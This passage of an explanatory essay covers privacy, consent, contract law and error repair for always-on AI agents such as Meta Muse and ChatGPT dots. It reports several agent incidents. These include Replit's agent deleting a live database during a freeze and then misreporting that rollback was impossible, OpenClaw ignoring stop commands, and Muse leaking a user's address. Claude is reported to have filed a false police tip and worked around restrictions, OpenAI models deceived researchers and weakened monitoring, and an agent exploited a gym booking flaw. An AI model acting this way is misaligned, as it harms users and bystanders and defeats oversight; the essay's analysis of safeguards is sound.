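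These instructions show what Meta designed Muse to do, but not how accurate or complete the pages are. A Meta spokesperson did not dispute TIME's findings, but said that Muse remembers what matters to users, "including information about others that you choose to share", and that each person decides how much access Muse gets and can tell it to forget things. Meta also says it does not share the data with its advertising system or other people's Muse agents, although it uses lessons from users' interactions, with identifying details removed, to improve the product.

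This reply addresses users' control much better than other people's. A user who connects an inbox shares thousands of messages without choosing each one, and the friends who wrote them did not choose to share any. Users can read what Muse has recorded in its files, but a friend has no similar way to check or correct the page about her. "There's no way to opt out," according to Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*.

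Even users can't be sure that a fact is gone once Muse forgets it. The message in which they shared it may stay in the chat, and TIME found an instruction telling Muse not to mention this. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has promised a stricter security option that would prevent even Meta from reading the information in a user's Muse, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). That would protect a friend's details from the company, but the user's Muse would still keep a page about her.

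In Meta's defense, people have long written down friends' birthdays and shown letters to a spouse or a secretary. Most senders expect this kind of sharing, and a birthday reminder is not very different. An hourly analysis of who is quarreling with whom goes well beyond what they expect, especially when a company stores the results. A friend might willingly tell someone about a family dispute but object to a permanent record of it.

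### When an employer switches the assistant on

At work, an administrator can make the first decision for everyone. OpenAI kept dots off by default for large organizations during a two-week preview that began on November 4, 2026. Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Turn On by Default November 18 for Enterprise and Edu* (2026), which relied on OpenAI's help pages, reported that dots would be available to members from November 18 unless an administrator opted out. Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Billing Moves to January 14, 2027 for Enterprise* (2026) reported that OpenAI later postponed the charges but not the new default. The postponement probably explains why Ortiz gave a January date for the change.

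The default lets employees create a dot, but each employee has to set up their own. For most applications, an employee also has to sign in before ChatGPT can use them, even after an administrator makes them available (OpenAI, *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT*, 2026). An employee who wants a dot therefore still takes part in the decision.

Colleagues of someone who uses a dot may not have consented to it. A dot can carry context across ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams, according to Keverenge. An employee who declines a dot may still write in a Slack channel that a coworker's dot can read. She may also feel unable to decline if her employer expects everyone to use one.

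Computer History, an OpenAI feature that records what people do in selected Mac applications and websites, is off by default in ChatGPT Business, the company's plan for smaller organizations. An administrator must enable it, and each member then decides whether to opt in. Members can pause it, choose which applications it covers, and delete entries. Under the default settings, employees can create dots but cannot use Computer History.

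When dots are on by default, employees don't have to wait months for a busy administrator to approve a useful tool, and companies already let plenty of software process work email. But an administrator who has not seen the setting has not weighed the benefits against the effects on staff. Requiring each organization to answer yes or no would delay dots slightly and make clear who was responsible.

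Employees may also misjudge what their employer can see. Members of Enterprise workspaces can lock a chat behind a PIN, but the conversation remains in the logs available for compliance checks, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. An employee who discussed her epilepsy in a locked chat might wrongly think the PIN hid it from her employer as well as from anyone who picked up her phone.

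### What data-protection law requires

Muse launched only in the United States, which has no general federal privacy law. It had reached the United Kingdom by late November, according to *Could Meta Muse change How You Use AI?* (Manga, 2026), and OpenAI extended dots to the UK and the European Economic Area in December. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or the UK's similar law therefore now applies to both companies' assistants there.

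The GDPR's purpose limitation rule requires organizations to collect personal data for specified, explicit purposes and not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. If a company tells users that it reads email "to find information you request", profiling their friends would be hard to justify as the same purpose. A broader description such as "to assist you" would not solve this, because the law requires a specific purpose.

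Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. The EU's highest court ruled in 2019, in the Planet49 case, that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. A prediction that someone would agree also fails to meet the GDPR's requirements.

Consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. A company can also rely on its legitimate interests, or someone else's, if the use is necessary and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh them. This is the most plausible ground for reading a correspondent's ordinary email, since asking every sender would be impractical. The correspondent could still object, and the company would normally have to tell her about the data it had obtained, unless that would take disproportionate effort.

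Health data has stronger protection. An organization needs a specific exception to process it, such as explicit consent, and legitimate interests are not enough. The same court ruled in 2022 that the protection also covers information that reveals a sensitive fact indirectly. An assistant that infers epilepsy from a pharmacy receipt is therefore probably processing health data, even if no email names the condition. If the receipt belonged to the user's friend, the user's consent would not count as the friend's.

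The GDPR does not apply to people acting for purely personal or household reasons, so someone who uses an assistant to remember a friend's birthday is unlikely to break it. The exemption does not cover the company that provides the assistant, or the mug shop owner when she handles customers' data.

European regulators consider employees' consent unreliable in most cases because few people can freely refuse their employer. An employer that deploys dots will usually need another legal ground, and must tell staff what the software does with their data. In Germany, a works council, which represents employees, also has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor them.

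The GDPR separately restricts decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organization may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them, or the person explicitly consents, and it must provide safeguards. Rejecting a job applicant is significant enough, but refusing a refund for a $20 mug probably isn't. In 2023 the EU's court held that even a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, the rule might still apply if an assistant ranks job applicants and a manager approves the ranking without reading it. The UK loosened its version of the rule in a 2025 act but kept stricter limits for sensitive data.

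Regulators have only begun to apply these rules to agents. In November 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, included agents in a report on emerging technology. In January 2026 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office published a report that it presented as early thinking rather than formal guidance. The office warned that developers might define purposes too broadly in order to allow open-ended tasks, and stressed that organizations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data. In February, Spain's regulator published more detailed advice on agents, and the Dutch regulator warned people not to use OpenClaw and similar agents on systems that hold sensitive data. These documents help predict how regulators will interpret the law but do not create new legal duties.

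In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the law to let companies rely on legitimate interests when developing and operating AI, subject to conditions including a right to object. It also proposed clarifying when companies may make automated decisions. These proposals have no legal force unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt them.

### Who is bound when software makes a contract

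Meta says Muse can fill out forms and negotiate for its user (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). Software is not a legal person, so it cannot be a party to a contract. The usual question is whether its actions bind the person or company that used it.

In the United States, an assistant can often commit its user to a contract that the user hasn't reviewed. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999 that allows two computer programs to form a contract even if no human knew about their actions or reviewed the terms. Someone who sets up an assistant to buy supplies therefore cannot escape an order just by showing that she never saw it.

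Older cases involved more predictable software. In *Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020, trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on a trading platform. The platform reversed the trades, arguing they were a mistake. Because the programs could only follow their instructions, the court looked at what the programmer had known when writing them, and it ruled against the platform. That approach is hard to apply to a language model, whose developers cannot foresee each deal.

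Suppose the mug shop owner authorizes her assistant to restock boxes and it orders 5,000 instead of 500. If the supplier had no reason to suspect an error, she will probably have to honor the order. If she has ordered 500 every month for two years and the supplier noticed the error, she has a better argument that there was a mistake. If she authorized the assistant only to read email, she could argue that the order was not hers at all, but the supplier might reply that she gave the assistant access to her account. Courts have decided few cases like this. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* held a company liable for its chatbot's statements, but did not involve an assistant buying something for a customer.

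In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a model law on automated contracting. Under one of its rules, the other party could not rely on an action by the software if the software's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. The model law is a proposal for countries to adopt and does not by itself bind the owner or her supplier.

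Consumers in the EU can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, with exceptions for goods such as fresh food and custom-made items. A business buying boxes does not have this right.

Asking before each purchase, as OpenAI's Wallet does, avoids much of the uncertainty. The seller must also be willing to deal with an assistant. ABC News reported that Amazon refused Muse access to its website and told users that "unauthorized AI" violated its conditions of use.

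### Making consent narrower and easier to withdraw

A connector could give access to only part of an account. According to OpenAI, companies can block ChatGPT from accessing Outlook emails that have certain sensitivity labels. This would keep a message about an employee's illness away from the assistant, but only if the sender had labeled it. Permissions can also differ by purpose. When employees let an internal site built with ChatGPT read their accounts, it can do so only while they are using it, and background tasks cannot reuse that access. If email connections worked the same way, the mug shop owner could have found her delivery date without authorizing a check every morning.

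Permissions could expire, as OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec proposed for an agent's scope of autonomy. But frequent renewals would cause approval fatigue. Ten permissions that each expired after 30 days would produce about 120 requests a year. The assistant could instead show all ten together every three months, switch off any the user had not used, and ask separately about sensitive ones such as health data.

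Users also need a list of everything the assistant is doing. OpenAI's new view of a dot's background activity is a start. A complete list would show who chose each task, what data it uses, when it last ran and how to stop it. It would also include the conclusions the assistant has stored, because a user can't object to a mistaken conclusion about her health or finances if she doesn't know it exists. Muse's files already show much of this, but only to users who know the files exist and are willing to read them.

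Giving other people a way to opt out is harder. A company could let anyone verify an email address and add it to an exclusion list. The assistant's harness would check the sender of each incoming message against the list before passing the message to the model. But the model could still see an excluded person's words when someone else quoted or forwarded them, and the company would have to keep some record of the address to honor the request.

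An opt-out that stopped assistants from reading any of a sender's messages could also harm the recipient. A landlord could use one to prevent a tenant's assistant from explaining an eviction notice. It would be fairer to let the tenant get help with any message she receives and let the landlord refuse a lasting profile. The assistant could then read the notice and draft a reply, but could not keep a page about the landlord's family, habits and disputes.

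## Errors in unattended work and how they are repaired

Permissions limit what an assistant may do, but it can still make mistakes within those limits. If a chatbot misreads the returns policy in one chat, the mug shop owner can correct the reply before she sends it. If a routine sends 30 replies a day with the same mistake and she notices after 14 days, 420 customers have received a wrong answer.

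The total number of bad replies is the number of bad replies sent per day multiplied by the detection delay in days, so halving the delay helps as much as halving the error rate. Halving the delay is often easier, because the owner can check sooner without waiting for a better model. A long delay also makes each error more harmful. A customer who received a wrong promise an hour ago has probably not acted on it, but after two weeks she may have mailed a broken mug back at her own expense.

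The owner doesn't have to read every reply. Suppose the mistake affects three of the 30 replies each day, such as those about sale items. If she reads five replies chosen at random, she has about a 43% chance each day of seeing a bad one. Assuming she recognizes it, she would on average find the fault in a little over two days, after about seven bad replies. Without checks, there would be 42 bad replies after two weeks.

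### How routines fail

A one-off error affects a single case. The model might read order 1063 as 1036, refund the wrong mug, and then handle the next hundred emails correctly. Someone who reads a few replies a day will usually miss an error this rare. Ordinary code that compares every refund with its order is more likely to catch it.

A persistent fault affects every case of a certain kind until someone fixes the cause, such as an outdated policy in the saved instruction or a wrong entry in the assistant's memory. It usually does more harm than a one-off error, but checking a small sample is likely to reveal it, and one correction stops it. The owner still has to repair the cases already affected.

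A routine can also stop without anyone noticing. If the connector to the shop's inbox loses its login on a Friday evening, customers get no replies all weekend and the owner gets no warning. ChatGPT's monitoring tasks send a message only when there is something to report, so a user who hears nothing cannot tell whether the task found nothing or stopped working. A short daily message, such as "30 emails read, 28 answered, 2 left for you", helps if the owner notices when it doesn't arrive. Separate software that alerts the owner when the message is missing would be safer. These failures are usually the easiest to repair, because the unanswered emails are still in the inbox.

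A false report of success can hide any of these problems. In an essay on what happens after AI goes wrong, Jack Vanlightly discusses a 2025 case in which Gemini CLI, a Google agent that works through typed commands, deleted a user's files. By the account of the user, Anurag Gupta, the agent tried to create a folder, the command failed, and the agent carried on as though the folder existed. It then tried to move his files there one at a time. Because the folder didn't exist, Windows gave each file the same new name, so each one overwrote the one before. Checking that the folder existed would have prevented the loss.

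### Incidents with and without a person present

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had been working with it for nine days, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes.

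The agent then told Lemkin that he could not recover the data with Replit's rollback function, which returns an application to an earlier saved state. He tried it anyway and it worked. His posts about the deletion and the successful rollback, reproduced by LatestLY, have the same date. As The Stack pointed out, Replit stated in its documentation that a rollback includes database changes.

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked and run commands without permission. This is weak evidence of the cause, because the same agent had just been wrong about the rollback. A more concrete problem, which Replit could fix, was that an agent working on a development version could reach the live database. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that this "should never be possible". The company began separating development and live databases automatically, improved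 its rollback system, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

Lemkin was there to question what the agent told him. If it had been running overnight and acted on its mistaken conclusion, it might have started rebuilding the database from scratch. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reported that the agent had also faked data. Invented records can make a loss harder to detect because the database no longer looks empty.

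The OpenClaw agent that deleted emails its owner wanted to keep also had a person watching it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X that she had told the agent to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval. It had followed this instruction for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox contained so much text that the harness had to condense the earlier conversation, and the condensed version left out the instruction to wait. Yue messaged the agent from her phone, telling it to stop, but it kept deleting until she ran to the computer and shut it down. An email connector set to refuse deletions without approval would have kept enforcing that limit after the instruction was lost.

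Meta's staff found other problems while testing Muse. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that Meta had human contractors handle some calls in an internal experiment, then withdrew it after employees raised privacy concerns. One contractor had made a racist remark during a call. In another incident, Muse gave a user's home address to someone on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited that person over. The user could cancel the visit, but the stranger would still know the address.

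On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police while working unattended. In an Anthropic test, the model was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page belonged to a police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled out the form to indicate that it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them 81 days later, on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026). They then found it in the records of the site, which had marked it as spam and had not forwarded it to them.

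| Incident | Main cause | Harm | Time until someone noticed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The agent could reach a live database during a freeze | It deleted business records | Short; the user was working with the agent | The user rolled the database back |
| OpenClaw inbox, February 2026 | The harness lost an instruction to ask first | The agent deleted emails | Minutes at most; the user was watching | The user shut the agent down |
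| Muse home address, 2026 | The assistant shared private information without permission | A stranger learned where the user lived | Not reported | Nobody could take the address back |
| False police tip, July 2026 | An open-ended test ran on real websites | The police site received false information | 81 days until the police knew | The police checked the record, and Anthropic changed its tests |

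The police tip was one of several cases Anthropic disclosed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for reading web pages. Anthropic attributed most of this behavior to "persistence", meaning that when a restriction keeps Claude from finishing a task, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. According to Fortune, OpenAI had disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behavior in September. In October, ABC News reported two further OpenAI cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

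Persistence is especially risky in unattended work. Suppose the mug shop's payment software rejects any refund over $25, and a customer is owed $40. An agent that stops leaves the customer waiting until morning, while a persistent agent might issue two $20 refunds. The customer would get the right amount, but the split would defeat the purpose of the limit.

Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world impact, and considered them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. The impact was low partly because of other people's precautions, such as the tip site's spam filter, and partly because the US government had not processed any of the visa applications by the time they came to light. Anthropic's tests filed one application on a government website in May and 19 more in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations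 After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). If someone had noticed the first application in May and fixed the cause, the other 19 might never have been filed. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, and it is changing Claude's training to make such behavior less likely.

### When an agent misreports its own work

People who leave an agent to work overnight usually begin the next day with its summary, and if the summary is wrong, they may have no reason to look further. This is why OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned matters for unattended work. The model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar,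 2026), which draws on a report in The Wall Street Journal, adds that the model had tried to deceive researchers and taken actions outside its assigned tasks.

OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but the company had to weigh this against unauthorized actions. The next day OpenAI launched dots, which ran on the older GPT-6 Astra.

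A more capable model can leave its user with more hidden errors if it is less honest about its failures. Suppose one model handles 100 refunds, gets ten wrong, and reports nine of those failures. Another gets only five wrong but reports all 100 as successful. If the user repairs every failure she hears about, one error remains with the weaker model and five with the stronger one. She would also have less reason to check the stronger model's work, since its reports show no failures.

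A user can reduce this risk by checking results somewhere the agent cannot edit, such as the payment company's own statement for refunds. Lemkin used an even simpler check. He pressed the rollback button and saw whether the data returned. He told Fortune that he would challenge such a claim in future.

### Repairing a refund routine

Suppose the mug shop's routine pays eight refunds a day, averaging $20 each. A formula in the owner's order list shifts by one row, so each customer's name is now next to the next customer's order number. The routine looks up the name, finds the wrong order, and refunds the card that paid for it. After 14 days it has sent $2,240 to 112 people who were owed nothing, and 112 others are still waiting for their refunds.

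Drafts would let the owner catch the error before any money moved. But a draft that read only "$20 for order 1063" would look fine. It would also need to show the name in the customer's email beside the name on the order, so that she could see the mismatch without opening another program. Even then, after seeing eight nearly identical drafts a day, she could start approving them without checking.

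With delayed sending, the routine would act without her approval but hold each payment for a time so that she could cancel it. Gmail has a similar feature that holds an email for up to 30 seconds, which is enough for someone who spots a typo immediately but not for an owner who is asleep. The hold has to be longer than the time between checks. With a 24-hour hold, an owner who checked every morning could cancel all the wrong refunds. If she was away for the 63 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning, the routine would prepare 21 refunds and send 13 of them before she returned. A longer hold would protect more of the money, but customers who were owed refunds would also wait longer.

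A snapshot is a saved copy of data from a particular moment. The owner could repair the order list with a snapshot from before the formula slipped, if she still had one. If she kept only the last seven daily copies, all of them would contain the fault by day 14. Restoring the whole list would erase everything added since the snapshot. Replit's rollback, for example, discards all later changes, whether the user or the AI made them. At ten orders a day, the owner would have to re-enter 140 orders. Copying only the correct columns from the old version would avoid this, though neither method would recover any money.

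The owner needs an action log to find the 112 people who should have been paid and the 112 who were. For each refund, it should record the customer's request, the order, the card, the amount and the time. The payment software should write the log rather than the model, because a model that looked up the wrong order would also put that order in its summary. Comparing the names in the log would also show her when the fault began. The Philadelphia police used this kind of record to look up the false tip and establish that nobody had acted on it.

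The owner now has to pay the customers who are still waiting. If she pays some by hand and then runs the corrected routine over the past two weeks of email, it could pay them again. Payment companies such as Stripe let a program attach an identifier to each payment, and they reject a second payment with the same identifier. An identifier based only on the customer's request would block the correct payments too, because the software has already recorded these 112 requests as paid. Each correction therefore needs its own identifier, such as "request 57, correction 1", which the software would accept only once.

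A spending limit would not have caught this fault, because the routine paid out the usual $160 a day. With a daily limit of $200, the shop would still have lost the full $2,240. The limit would help if a routine got stuck and paid the same $20 refund 50 times in one day. It would stop the routine after ten payments, instead of letting it pay out $1,000.

Ordinary code could have caught the error much sooner by comparing the name on each request with the name on the order and pausing the routine when they differed. Some mismatches are harmless, such as when a mug was a gift. If one request in 20 has a harmless mismatch, pausing at every mismatch would stop the routine unnecessarily about every two and a half days. Pausing only after three in a row would cause a false stop about once every three years, assuming the harmless mismatches are independent. With the slipped formula, that rule would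 have paused the routine in about nine hours, after three wrong refunds totaling $60.

Once the money has gone, the owner can only take compensating actions. She should first stop the routine and fix the list, because a faulty routine could send its corrections to the wrong people too. She should then pay the customers who are still waiting and ask those refunded by mistake to return the money. If 60 of the 112 do so, the shop loses $1,040. At five minutes for each mistaken refund, the repair also takes her more than nine hours.

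| What the fault affected | What the owner can do | What she cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| The order list | Copy the correct columns from an old version | Nothing, if a good copy exists |
| Refunds still on hold | Cancel them | Nothing |
| Refunds already paid | Ask the recipients to return them | The money that people keep |
| Customers who waited | Pay them and apologize | The time they waited, and any who stopped buying |
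| Emails that named another customer | Ask the recipients to delete them | The privacy of a customer whose details someone has read |

Recovery in the earlier incidents also depended on saved copies. Lemkin could restore a database because Replit had kept earlier versions of it. A deleted email may still be in a trash folder, and Gmail keeps messages there for 30 days.

### Research on undoing an agent's actions

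Database engineers faced this problem long before language models. *Sagas*, a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, proposed dividing a long job into short steps and writing a compensating action for each one in advance. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. If it had booked a traveler's flight and then her hotel, for example, it might cancel the hotel and then the flight. She would still have to pay any cancellation fee, so the compensating actions would not undo everything.

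Shishir Patil and colleagues applied similar ideas to language models in *GoEX* (2024). They argued that people often find it easier to judge an action by its result than to judge the code or command beforehand. This works only if the person can reverse a bad result or has limited the damage in advance, so their system combined an undo function with restrictions on what the model could reach. In the refund case, the owner would notice a payment to a stranger much more easily than she would find the slipped formula beforehand. But a refund is difficult to undo, so she would have to see the result while the payment was still on hold.

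An agent can also use undo to try several solutions. *STRATUS*, a 2025 paper by researchers at the University of Illinois and IBM, describes a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services. When a repair makes the service worse, the system reverses the changes and tries something else. On two sets of simulated faults, it solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier agents. The comparison is between whole systems, so undo accounts for only part of the difference.

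The result is encouraging for work on computers, where software can measure whether a service is healthy and restore its earlier settings. In a support inbox, no instrument detects that a customer has received a misleading answer, and an agent cannot take back a reply to try a better one. It is therefore safer to give agents freedom over files, code and calendars, where changes can be undone, than over messages and payments.

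### Who should notice, and who pays

The people harmed by a fault often have the best chance of noticing it, but their complaints may not reach anyone. The 112 customers waiting for refunds have more reason to write than the strangers who received the money, but if each customer waits a week before asking, the routine will have made 56 wrong payments by the time the first one writes. Her email goes to the support inbox, where the same routine reads it, finds a payment recorded for her request, and replies that the refund is on its way. Complaints about a routine should go to a person, who should also be alerted to any unusual rise in questions such as "where is my refund?"

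Some victims cannot tell that an agent was involved. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) describes an Australian man who asked OpenClaw, running on Claude, to book a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the gym's software that let it book months further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another person from a waitlist, which the user had not requested. That person might have assumed that the class was full. They would have had a fair chance of attending only if the gym or the agent's user had discovered the removal before the class.

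Each routine therefore needs a named person who checks its results and can stop it. In a small shop this is the owner. In a larger company, somebody has to take over a routine if the employee who created it changes jobs, because it may go on running. The company that makes the assistant should watch for faults that individual users cannot see. A shop owner with one strange refund may think she made a mistake, while the maker could notice the same error in a thousand shops. But to do that, the maker would need information about what its customers' assistants were doing, which raises the same privacy questions as Muse's records.

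The mug shop has to pay the customers it owes, whoever caused the delay, much as Air Canada was held responsible for its chatbot. It can usually demand the mistaken refunds back, since people generally have no right to keep money paid in error, but suing over a $20 refund would cost far more than $20. The maker of the assistant is unlikely to cover the rest, because software companies commonly limit what they owe customers, often to the fees paid over some period. If the owner pays $20 a month and the limit is one year's fees, she could recover at most $240 of her $1,040 loss, and only if she could show that the maker was responsible.

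One reasonable principle is that whoever could have prevented an error most cheaply should bear its cost. For the slipped formula, that is probably the owner, although the maker could have included a name check in every refund routine. For Lemkin's database, it was Replit, because only Replit could separate development from live data for all its users. Anthropic chose to run its tests on real websites, so Anthropic, rather than the police who had to look into the false tip, should bear the cost of that error.

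If the maker had to pay for every error, it could protect itself with constant approval prompts, which would bring back approval fatigue. If it paid for nothing, it would have less reason to build holds, logs and pauses, which users rarely notice until something goes wrong. A contract could divide the cost by cause. The maker would cover losses when its software exceeded a limit the user had set, and the user would cover losses from a wrong instruction or a faulty order list. They would need a reliable action log to tell which had happened. The contract would not cover the stranger on the gym's waitlist, who had agreed to nothing and would have to seek compensation from the gym, the agent's user or the companies behind the software.
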